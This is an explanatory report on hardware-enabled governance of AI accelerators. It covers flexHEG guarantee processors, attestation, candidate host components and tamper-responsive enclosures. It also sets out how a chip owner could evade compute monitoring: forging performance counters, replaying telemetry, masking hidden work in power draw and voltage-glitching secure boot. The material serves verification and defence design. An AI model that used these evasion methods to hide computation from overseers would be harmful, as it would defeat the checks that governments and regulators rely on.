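# Hardware-enabled governance: technical options for flexible guarantees on AI chips

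## What hardware-enabled governance is

Hardware-enabled governance means building features into AI chips, or into the equipment around them, that let an owner prove what the chips did or that limit what the chips can do. These chips, called accelerators, are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a leading model requires thousands of them. Most of those in use are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC of Taiwan, so their supply is more concentrated than that of most other AI inputs.

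Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Each wants evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors could get it by reading the other side's training code, data and logs, but those are the secrets each side most wants to keep, and such a detailed inspection could pass technology to a rival. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal solution as a third party who sees everything and reports only whether the rule holds. They think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers trust. Within a single country, a cloud company might do the job (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Between rivals, Petrie and colleagues propose using hardware instead. A device next to the accelerator would have access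 to the confidential details but release only a short signed statement, for instance that a training run stayed below X FLOP.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a large body of examples well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The same accelerators can do both, so the total number of operations alone is not enough to determine whether anyone trained a model.

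### The parts of an AI rack

Data centres install accelerators in racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. One current rack, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by the start of December 2026. That is about 72,000 GPUs a month, and any scheme in which people inspect or modify individual chips has to work at that scale.

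The host processor, a CPU, prepares data and sends instructions to the accelerator, which does the arithmetic. The accelerator keeps the weights and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the chip. Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Nvidia. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so the chips exchange results constantly. Within a rack, they use NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection, which gives each GPU 3.6 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Traffic to other racks goes through a network interface controller (NIC) at 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) a second per GPU. A monitor at the NIC therefore has much less data to handle than one on the NVLink connections, but it does not capture data that the rack's 72 GPUs send only to each other.

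The baseboard management controller, a small computer that operators use to manage the machine, sits outside the path of this traffic. According to Lenovo's documentation for the previous generation of the rack, the controller in a compute tray monitors the inventory, changes settings, updates firmware and collects service data.

Nvidia gives a Rubin GPU a peak rate of 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for training in its four-bit number format. At that rate, a full rack could perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2.2 × 10²³ in a day. One rack would take some 460 days to reach a hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, while 1,000 racks would take about eleven hours. Real runs would take longer because they fall short of peak rates, but the proportion would still hold. Because a run can be spread across so many chips, a counter on one chip cannot show whether a developer broke the limit. Someone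 has to know which chips worked on the same model and add up their counts.

### From hashes to attestation

A verifier who will never see the model needs some other reason to believe a statement about it. Cryptography supplies part of that reason.

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer hands over the hash of a training log today and shows the log itself next year, the verifier can confirm that the log hasn't changed. Only the holder of a secret key can use it to produce a digital signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

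Secure boot checks the signature on a chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the device, at start-up. The chip refuses firmware that an authorised party, usually the manufacturer, has not signed. An old version may have a genuine signature but also a known flaw, so with rollback protection the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware. Neither measure fully protects against someone with physical access to the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common attack is to load altered firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which makes an unprotected chip accept the firmware.

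Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key held in its own circuits. A verifier then compares the hash with that of an approved version. Nvidia offers attestation for the CPUs, GPUs, NICs, firmware and drivers of the Vera Rubin rack, but it also supplies the approved hashes, so the verifier must trust Nvidia to know which software a device loaded. Attestation does not show whether that software would catch a forbidden training run. It also underlies confidential computing, in which code runs in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.

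### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People use the terms monitoring, verification and enforcement loosely, but the engineering behind them differs a great deal. Monitoring collects data about how chips are running, such as power draw, network traffic or operation counts. Verification tests a particular claim against such data, as when a regulator checks a developer's statement that last month's run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Enforcement prevents or halts a forbidden run.

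Enforcement requires more than verification. Attested software can yield good evidence about the runs it covers, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, nothing obliges the owner to use it. The owner can run other software that has no checks. To bind the owner's future conduct, a mechanism has to control the accelerator itself and keep controlling it after the owner changes their mind.

How secure the hardware must be depends on who might attack it. A covert adversary cheats only if it can avoid detection, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as covert. The risk of whistleblowers limits how many people the company can involve. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees took part, as an example of how large such a conspiracy can get. Random inspections limit physical tampering to changes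 that are hard to spot, or to a few devices that the company could plausibly report as lost. A state that secretly violates a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and it may have helped design the hardware, which would have given it a chance to plant subtle weaknesses. A state that has openly abandoned the treaty could assign thousands, and it has no reason to avoid breaking seals.

A tamper-evident barrier, which leaves a detectable trace of tampering, is enough against a covert adversary. A trace won't stop an overt adversary, so the barrier must be tamper-responsive, meaning that it erases the keys or disables the chip before the attacker gets through. Parties who want only verification therefore need considerably easier engineering than parties who want enforcement. The number of devices an attacker must compromise also depends on the attacker's goal. One may be enough to steal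 a model's weights, but escaping a licensing rule at a useful scale might require modifying thousands or even millions of accelerators.

### FlexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the best-developed attempt to serve all these purposes with one design. A guarantee here is a claim about a chip's past or future use that another party can check or that the hardware enforces. The design has two parts: a guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator and checks or enforces the rules, and a secure enclosure, a physical barrier around the hardware that reveals tampering or reacts to it. The processor is small and simple enough for outsiders to audit.

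To support the claim that a run used less than X FLOP, the guarantee processor beside each accelerator records the work done there. The processors identify themselves to one another with signatures, exchange their records over encrypted links and add them up for the whole run. If the total is below X, they issue a signed certificate saying so, without revealing the exact figure, the model or the data. The verifier has to trust the guarantee processor, which is why Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source. The verifier doesn't have to trust the owner, because the enclosure keeps the owner from accessing the signing key. This outline doesn't explain how the processor can verify that the accelerator did the reported work, and much of the design effort goes into that problem.

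"Flexible" refers partly to the logic. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, so it can evaluate any rule that someone can write as a program, given the right measurements. Parties named in advance can also approve new rules without anyone replacing the hardware. The same device can therefore support many kinds of guarantee. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the idea, lists limits on FLOP and on the size of datasets, proof that a developer did not use certain training data, expiring licences for large computations, compulsory evaluations during big training runs, and encryption that lets a model run only on other flexHEG devices. A fixed circuit that counted operations would be easier to build and audit, but it could count only what its designers had chosen. Updatable rules also create a security risk, because anyone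 who gains control of the updates can change the rules.

The idea grew out of earlier work on monitoring. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring the computing behind large training runs to verify that they follow rules. In January 2024 two American research organisations published reports on chip-based mechanisms. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Kulp and colleagues wrote a working paper for RAND on mechanisms that might exempt some chips from export controls. The flexHEG memo followed in August 2024 and cites both. Its original concept came from the researcher David Dalrymple, who then wrote an overview with Petrie, Aarne and Nora Ammann. The overview opens a three-part report published in April 2025 and commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and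 Invention Agency. The second part covers engineering and the third covers international treaties.

The standard of security changed between the memo and the report. The memo requires that any technically viable way around the check, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, leave the chip permanently inoperable. In the report, Petrie and Aarne consider the system secure enough if most actors would lose more than they gain by circumventing it. They count on intelligence services, random inspections and whistleblowers to make up part of the difference. The later standard is more useful for judging actual hardware, because a mechanism can meet it for one purpose and fail it for another. But it is harder to define precisely, since it depends on how much a given state would give up to cheat.

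Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements. Besides security, many concern the burden on the people who run the data centre, including extra power, cooling, slower connections, false alarms and obstacles to repair. Their rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent where regulation requires the system, and 20 per cent where it has high-level political backing. Repair is a serious constraint because technicians need frequent access to the machines, which a sealed enclosure would make harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones.

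Demand for such tools became more pressing in 2026. Reuters reported that on 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. It does not mention chips, but accelerators are among the few things rivals could check to verify each other's compliance with a slowdown.

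### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these mechanisms varies widely in strength. Much of it comes from design studies, such as the ARIA report, in which researchers reason from published specifications and known attacks. A design study can show that the parts fit together on paper or that two requirements conflict, but it cannot reveal attacks that nobody has thought of. Simulations can estimate quantities such as how often a check would miss cheating, but the estimates are only as good as the assumptions about how the cheater behaves.

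Laboratory tests use real equipment in place of some of those assumptions. One flexHEG prototype, for example, takes high-resolution measurements of power draw. Such tests usually involve a few devices and attackers with a laboratory's budget instead of a state's. A deployed system shows whether a manufacturer can build a mechanism in quantity and whether customers can tolerate it, but only for the threat its maker designed it for. Nvidia sells confidential computing to customers who want to keep their data from the cloud provider. An owner who wants to deceive a treaty partner poses a different threat.

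Expert assessment has to replace testing when there is nothing yet to test. The memo grades its proposed components on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system). Its colour code covers levels 2 to 6. The stated aim was to bring every component to at least level 7, a prototype working in its intended setting, and to have compelling prototypes to show by the end of 2025.

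## Where a guarantee processor could sit

Where a guarantee processor sits determines which data it can read, whether it can stop a computation, how an owner might bypass it, and which companies must help install it. Petrie and Aarne judge the possible positions against their 25 requirements, which fall under six goals.

To support guarantees about past and future use, the system has to run general-purpose programs, read data about the workload, keep accurate time, check rules automatically and control whether the accelerator operates. It has to withstand both physical tampering and attacks that leave the hardware intact, and keep its messages and stored data confidential. It must accept new rules only when the designated parties have approved them. Outsiders must be able to confirm that it contains no hidden surveillance, hidden controls or deliberate weaknesses.

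Nine requirements limit the burden on developers. They cover cost, power, cooling, fit with standard racks, connection speed, false alarms, reliability, the work of demonstrating compliance and disruption to development. Petrie and Aarne also wanted the system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, to work with different accelerators, and to be quick to install if countries agreed a treaty without having spent years preparing together. A system that meets only some of these goals can still be useful, for example to check past training runs.

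### Four ways to modify an accelerator

An accelerator designer could build the guarantee processor into the main chip or onto its circuit board. On the chip, the processor can directly access internal data and the operations it is meant to restrict, so it can block use as well as report it. An attacker would have to alter circuits or signals inside the chip to bypass it, which is much harder than interfering with a cable or a plug-in board. The factory would also print the processor and the accelerator from the same mask, the template for a chip's circuits, so nobody could divert accelerators before the processor was added. But integration depends on the accelerator designer, whose circuits are proprietary. It also takes the longest and does nothing for chips already in use.

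The data that retrofitted hardware can access depends on where it attaches to the machine. A probe on the power supply measures only current. A device in a PCIe slot, the standard socket for plug-in components, might read the accelerator's HBM through direct memory access, in which one device reads another's memory without the CPU handling each transfer. The trays in Nvidia's Blackwell racks have eight PCIe slots for drives, and some of these slots may be free. As of April 2025, however, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory this way, so Nvidia might have to change it before such a device could work alongside it.

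A retrofitted device can stop the accelerator only if the accelerator depends on it, for instance because the device has replaced the NIC and carries the network traffic. Access to memory alone isn't enough. An owner could try to disconnect the device or feed it false signals, so the secure enclosure would have to cover the connection between the device and the accelerator. Retrofitting requires less work from the accelerator's designer than the integrated route, but whoever normally manages the component, such as the operator, still has to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitting may matter most for countries that are not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips.

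A firmware update could turn a processor already inside the machine into a guarantee processor, with access to whatever data that component can already see. Firmware can also block use. In a simple version, the accelerator stops working unless a regulator periodically renews its authorisation, which happens only after auditors have received evidence about recent workloads. To bypass the block, an owner would have to defeat secure boot, for instance with a voltage attack, or find a flaw in the approved firmware. The component's manufacturer has to sign the update, and it need not be the accelerator's designer, because several companies make the parts of an accelerator system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also counts NICs and network switches as possible hosts, and notes that some mechanisms may need only new firmware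 or drivers.

The easiest option for outsiders is to write software for the CPUs that manage the accelerators. This software can record all the training code and data. EQTY Lab, a company working on this approach, uses keys held in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software that a machine loads when it starts. It then uses a session key to sign the code and data loaded later, and an auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures. The software could refuse forbidden jobs, but the owner could avoid this by running different software.

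An attacker might also break into the protected area of the CPU where the software runs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists several practical attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For use between countries, they see it as a stopgap while engineers develop more trusted hardware.

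### Components that could host it

Several components already in the machine could serve as the guarantee processor. The management cores on the AI chip itself are the closest to the computation. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these small processors on each GPU, using the open RISC-V architecture. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the CPU and has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Nvidia also appears to have formally verified the security logic on these cores, meaning it proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. But the chip's design is proprietary, and Monfared and colleagues note that the firmware is also closed-source, so a rival government would have to trust Nvidia's account of what both do.

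A processor inside the HBM would have direct access to the weights and intermediate results. It could take snapshots of them and recompute a random fraction of the results to check the rest of the hardware. All leading accelerators use HBM, which is hard to manufacture, so an owner could not easily substitute an unmonitored version. Memory is also simpler than most other parts of the system and differs less between brands of accelerator. However, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, HBM had little or no programmable computing ability. Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some, but their purpose was to make AI calculations more efficient.

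The NIC is further from the computation but easier to replace. Modern NICs contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they can read HBM through direct memory access. Amazon fits its own NICs to Nvidia's NVL72 racks, so a second manufacturer can evidently supply the part. Amazon's Nitro system already uses the NIC as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider it very difficult to tap a chip's connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips. NIC-level equipment carries less data, has more open specifications and is more modular.

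They also warn that monitoring farther from the chip may reveal too little to be useful. A processor in the NIC would depend on its memory reads to monitor work that stays on a rack's NVLink connections. Keeping the NIC fast enough for each new generation is also a problem. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles 800 gigabits a second, half of what each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can send through its NICs.

The least disruptive place for a guarantee processor is the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), a standard plug-in board for server management and security. It does the work of a baseboard management controller, but operators can swap it without replacing the motherboard. Nvidia's version for the NVL72 is 10 per cent smaller than the standard, with the same electrical interfaces. The module already receives data such as power use, and it might be able to read HBM over PCIe. The workload's data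 does not pass through the module, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings, and it could not block that data.

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside developers to modify. They suggest working on less disruptive components and accepting weaker security if data-centre operators and chip designers offer little help.

### How an owner could falsify the data

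Petrie and Aarne identify five kinds of measurement. Each would require a different kind of deception.

| Source | What it could show | What an owner would have to do to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The state of the workload and the model's architecture | Intercept a read as it passes through the machine's PCIe components and return false data |
| Instructions | The kernels (small programs) that the CPU sends to the accelerator | Make the accelerator execute something other than the kernels it received |
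| Network traffic | Which accelerators work together and what they exchange | Move data over a hidden connection, such as a secret bridge between clusters |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory accesses and use of connections | Change the readings in software |
| Power | The type of workload and unusual patterns of computation | Tamper with the supply or the probe, or change how the workload uses energy |

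Performance counters are the easiest to falsify. According to Monfared and colleagues, someone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress them, and even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an owner could also replay readings from a permitted workload while running a hidden one. The weakness is in how the counters are read, since genuine readings are informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, found that nine standard counters, sampled once a second, were enough to identify training with high accuracy. Their result holds against a dishonest owner only if hardware protects the monitoring software, the path it uses to read the counters and its channel to the verifier.

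The interlock has the guarantee processor carry network traffic, which makes the traffic harder to fake because the receiving accelerators need the real data to continue. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring traffic much further from the accelerators, using taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of whatever passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. No accelerator needs modification. An owner could still run a hidden job inside the building, but the taps are meant to stop its results from getting out unrecorded.

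A power meter outside the chip doesn't depend on the owner's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that an auditor could clamp one onto an existing cable, although they tested their detection method only on simulated data. A probe on a single GPU gives more detail but requires physical access to the machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would probably need continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator.

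An accurate power reading can still mislead. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham write the power *P* of a machine at any moment as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes and *P*₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle consumption. The meter gives only *P*. The owner can change *r* by choosing a different number format, different values to multiply or a different voltage. An owner could therefore declare a calculation that would normally take a lot of energy, run it economically and spend the difference on hidden work. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the three researchers calculated that, in the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work greater than the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier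 can rerun the declared work and see how much energy it takes.

So power is the hardest of the five to forge, but it is a weak indicator of how much computing took place. It works best as a check on other measurements, because an owner who forges a counter must also make the power trace match.

### Why it might need 1/192 of a Blackwell

Even authentic memory readings do not prove that the accelerator used the declared calculation to produce a particular result. The guarantee processor can test this by repeating some of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip divides its calculations among 192 streaming multiprocessors, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor should be able to double-check one of them. This would take roughly 0.5 per cent of the chip's computing power, while checking all of them at once would take as much computing power as the chip itself has.

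A small sample can be enough if the owner cannot predict which calculations the processor will check. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for their traffic records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. The formula also applies to recomputed results, provided the processor receives the true inputs and outputs.

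Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power could be workable. Even so, 1/192 is a lot for a device that outsiders should be able to audit. For a Rubin GPU, 1/192 of the peak training rate would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Existing security processors could handle a minimal version of the job, such as signing certificates and verifying updates, but they are far slower than that. The cost looks like less of a problem. If it rises in proportion to computing power, an extra 0.5 per cent would fit within the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in ordinary circumstances, with some left over for the enclosure.

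### One processor, many blocks or existing counters

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three architectures for measuring use on the chip, including FlexHEG, which has a single enclosed processor. One processor is easier to harden physically than many scattered circuits, but it is a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody had published an answer to how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through the processor.

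*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip instead. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as routing data, and stops when its authorisation runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding logic. Ansari objects that the blocks are exposed all over the chip, with no single barrier to protect them. But Petrie lists a secure enclosure as a possible addition, so a designer could combine the blocks with an enclosure.

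The blocks also provide less information than a guarantee processor. Each one counts down an allowance of operations, so the authority that grants the allowances can cap the total amount of computing but can't learn from them what the computing was for. Enforcing a rule about training data or compulsory evaluations would still require a processor that reads the workload.

Ansari's third option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. The H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari suggests using them in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and using enclosed guarantee processors for international verification.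 This division makes sense because a state that runs its own data centre can forge the readings, while a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company cannot, since they control only their own software, as Rahman and Tajdari point out.

### Deeper integration and its costs

The closer the guarantee processor is to the accelerator's arithmetic, the better its data and the harder it is to tamper with. But a processor deep inside an accelerator is part of a design that the manufacturer keeps secret, whereas auditors could examine a separate component without learning how the accelerator works. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining a processor on the main chip to dedicated blocks whose design the manufacturer would publish. Even then, auditors would need some assurance about the connections between those blocks and the rest of the chip, because a guarantee processor that receives false data will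 sign false statements.

Deep integration also ties the work to one product. Firmware for the management cores on an Nvidia GPU would not carry over to a Google TPU, whereas a processor in the NIC can treat the accelerator largely as a black box. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend starting with the NIC and developing the guarantee processor as an open-source block of circuitry. Manufacturers could later build the same block into other components or add it to accelerator boards as a separate chiplet.

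## How an accelerator can be sealed against tampering

The owner of a data centre can open its machines, and with access to the wiring could feed a guarantee processor false readings or copy the key that signs its statements. The processor is therefore only as trustworthy as the secure enclosure around it. How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the owner is making a claim about the past or a promise about the future.

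### Evidence of tampering and response to it

Suppose a company states that its chips trained no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP last year. An inspector who finds a broken seal on one machine can discount everything that machine has signed since the previous inspection and ask the company to explain. The discovery can discredit the claim even if it comes months after the tampering. For this purpose, the enclosure only has to prevent anyone from opening and reclosing many machines without leaving a trace.

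Now suppose the company promises that its chips will block any such run next year. An inspector who finds the broken seal in December cannot undo a run that finished in June, so the enclosure has to react during the attack and permanently disable the accelerator. Erasing the signing key would not be enough, because that would only stop the machine from issuing certificates. The accelerator could still multiply matrices, and a state that has openly left a treaty does not need certificates.

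Petrie and Aarne analyse four scenarios, which differ in who the attacker is and what the enclosure has to achieve.

| Scenario | Attacker | What the enclosure has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company that wants to avoid discovery | Show tampering at a random inspection |
| Treaty verification | A state that cheats in secret and may have helped design the hardware | Keep traces that the state's own specialists cannot hide |
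| Treaty enforcement | A state that breaks the treaty openly | Disable each accelerator before the attacker gains control of it |
| Protection of model weights | Foreign spies, other outsiders or rogue employees | Erase keys and data immediately and alert the owner |

The owner is on the defenders' side only in the last case, and the attackers can still be formidable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model, so the enclosure must respond at once. It doesn't have to destroy the chip, but it must make the attack known so that nobody puts a compromised machine back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate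 any that stops sending it.

They expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially, since AI developers want to protect their weights. Such products would solve part of the treaty problem. But a company that buys an enclosure to keep thieves out will probably want to be able to open it for repairs, and a treaty partner would have to make sure the company could not use that access to cheat.

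### Detecting a breach

The simplest safeguard is a seal that nobody can remove and replace without visible damage, kept under camera surveillance. Inspectors already monitor nuclear material this way, and data centres typically have cameras running continuously. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest mounting components so that disassembly is obvious, and embedding them in materials that are difficult to work with, which would make it expensive to modify chips on an industrial scale. Seals need no battery and cannot destroy a chip by mistake. But a seal does not stop an attack, and inspectors learn of the damage only when they next check the seal or the recording.

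A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect a breach. In one design, a fine conducting track winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit inside measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (the charge it holds at a given voltage). Cutting through a wall disturbs the track and changes the reading.

Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of the wall. A transmitter emits radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the contents. An object pushed through a gap changes the reflections. This method could suit an enclosure that needs openings for cooling. However, when Petrie and Aarne wrote, the developers of the prototype they cite had tested detection only with metal probes.

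Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and rapid changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne propose spreading many sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues propose having different kinds of protection check one another, which makes it harder for attackers to study each part separately. All this equipment needs power even when the machine is unplugged, so the enclosure needs a battery. The equipment may also need continuous power during shipping, which O'Gara and colleagues compare to keeping perishable goods refrigerated.

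A sensor that works in a laboratory may still make a poor security product. *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, criticizes recent research on detecting board tampering for rarely discussing implementation errors or the architecture of the whole system.

### Keys that depend on the enclosure

A physically unclonable function (PUF) could protect a device without needing a battery. It measures the small manufacturing differences that make each object unique and turns the measurements into a secret key. Designers usually base PUFs on a chip's memory cells, which doesn't protect the rest of the machine. An enclosure PUF would instead use the electrical properties of a conducting mesh in the enclosure's walls. The device measures the mesh each time it starts and computes the key from the result. If someone has cut the mesh, the measurements change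 and the device can't recover the key, so it can't sign statements or decrypt its stored data.

Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. Active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a single circuit that derives the key at start-up and then monitors continuously for tampering, so that it can delete the key and any decrypted data. The key is more exposed once the device starts using it, because it passes through ordinary circuits. One defence is to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the mesh.

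A PUF is better suited to verifying claims about a chip's past than to guaranteeing how the chip will behave in the future. To stop a chip from working after a breach, the designer has to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But many devices share the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated adversary would need to obtain it only once to unlock all its chips, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

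### Disabling the chip

Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a GPU could likewise erase the key it needs to start up, or the calibration constants for its connections to other components. This would leave the chip intact, so an owner who found replacements for the erased data could use it again, whereas physically damaging the chip would prevent reuse.

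Large capacitors could charge during normal operation and, after a breach, apply a damaging voltage to critical parts of the chip. This requires fairly simple additions to the existing circuitry and no change to the main chip, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for retrofitting.

An antifuse is a tiny link that starts disconnected and connects permanently under high voltage. A designer could embed thousands or millions of them throughout an accelerator and make the chip work only when they are in a particular pattern. A tamper response would connect them at random or all at once, ruining the pattern and disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective but unsuitable for existing accelerators, since the antifuses must be built into the chip from the start.

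A more experimental proposal is to coat the surface of the chip with nanothermite, a reactive material that would produce enough local heat to destroy the circuits. Because the coating goes on top of the circuits, a manufacturer might be able to add it without redesigning them, but it would lie directly in the path of the chip's cooling. Mehmet Sencan (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, tested physical destruction on GPUs and found that only some arrangements worked. Anyone deploying them would first have to meet safety and permit requirements.

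A self-destruct mechanism also endangers honest owners. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the self-destruct mechanism fully separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise, a rival who broke into the processors could destroy a whole data centre's chips.

False alarms are harder to eliminate. Suppose that each enclosure holds one chip and gives a false alarm once in 100 years. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then have 160 false alarms a year. If each one destroys an accelerator, the owner loses 1 per cent of the chips every year. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts three years, and over that time false alarms alone would destroy about 3 per cent of the chips, more than the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne would ordinarily tolerate. A false alarm would cost the owner much less if it only erased keys and the owner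 had an approved way to restore them.

### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat that has to leave the enclosure. The designer can put the tamper barrier between the chip and its cooling plate or around both.

The barrier must conduct all the heat across the narrow gap between chip and plate. The temperature difference across it equals the power multiplied by its thermal resistance, so at 1,200 watts, each additional 0.01 °C per watt of thermal resistance makes the chip 12 °C hotter. The barrier therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which leaves little room for sensors.

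A barrier around the cooling plate has more space, but the coolant has to pass through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path to the chip, and using radio sensing to check that the foam's shape hasn't changed. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar protective layer, or a closed loop inside the barrier could transfer its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger at the wall. For a rack of 72 such chips, the exchanger would have to transfer about 86 kilowatts of heat from the GPUs alone.

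An enclosure that allowed only air cooling would be of little use for the densest machines. Racks such as the NVL72 need liquid cooling to pack their chips closely, which shortens the cables and speeds up communication. If the enclosure is smaller than the rack, those cables also have to cross its boundary. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast connections between chips as unsolved problems for tamper protection.

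### Chip, tray, rack or building

A larger enclosure needs less adaptation to a particular accelerator, and operators can install it more easily if it matches the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. But it contains more parts that can fail, and someone has to open it to repair them.

Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, which is equivalent to 3,150 a year, or 0.2 per chip. The results below assume that every interruption would require opening an enclosure and that the interruptions were spread evenly.

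| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Openings per enclosure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tray | 4 | 0.8 |
| Rack | 72 | 14 |
| Building | 16,000 | 3,150 |

These figures are upper limits for that run. Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, so they would account for at most 11 of the 14 openings of a rack, and some of these problems clear after a restart. The rate may also differ for newer chips. The cluster as a whole would need the same number of openings whatever the size of the enclosure, but opening a rack gives a technician access to 72 chips instead of one.

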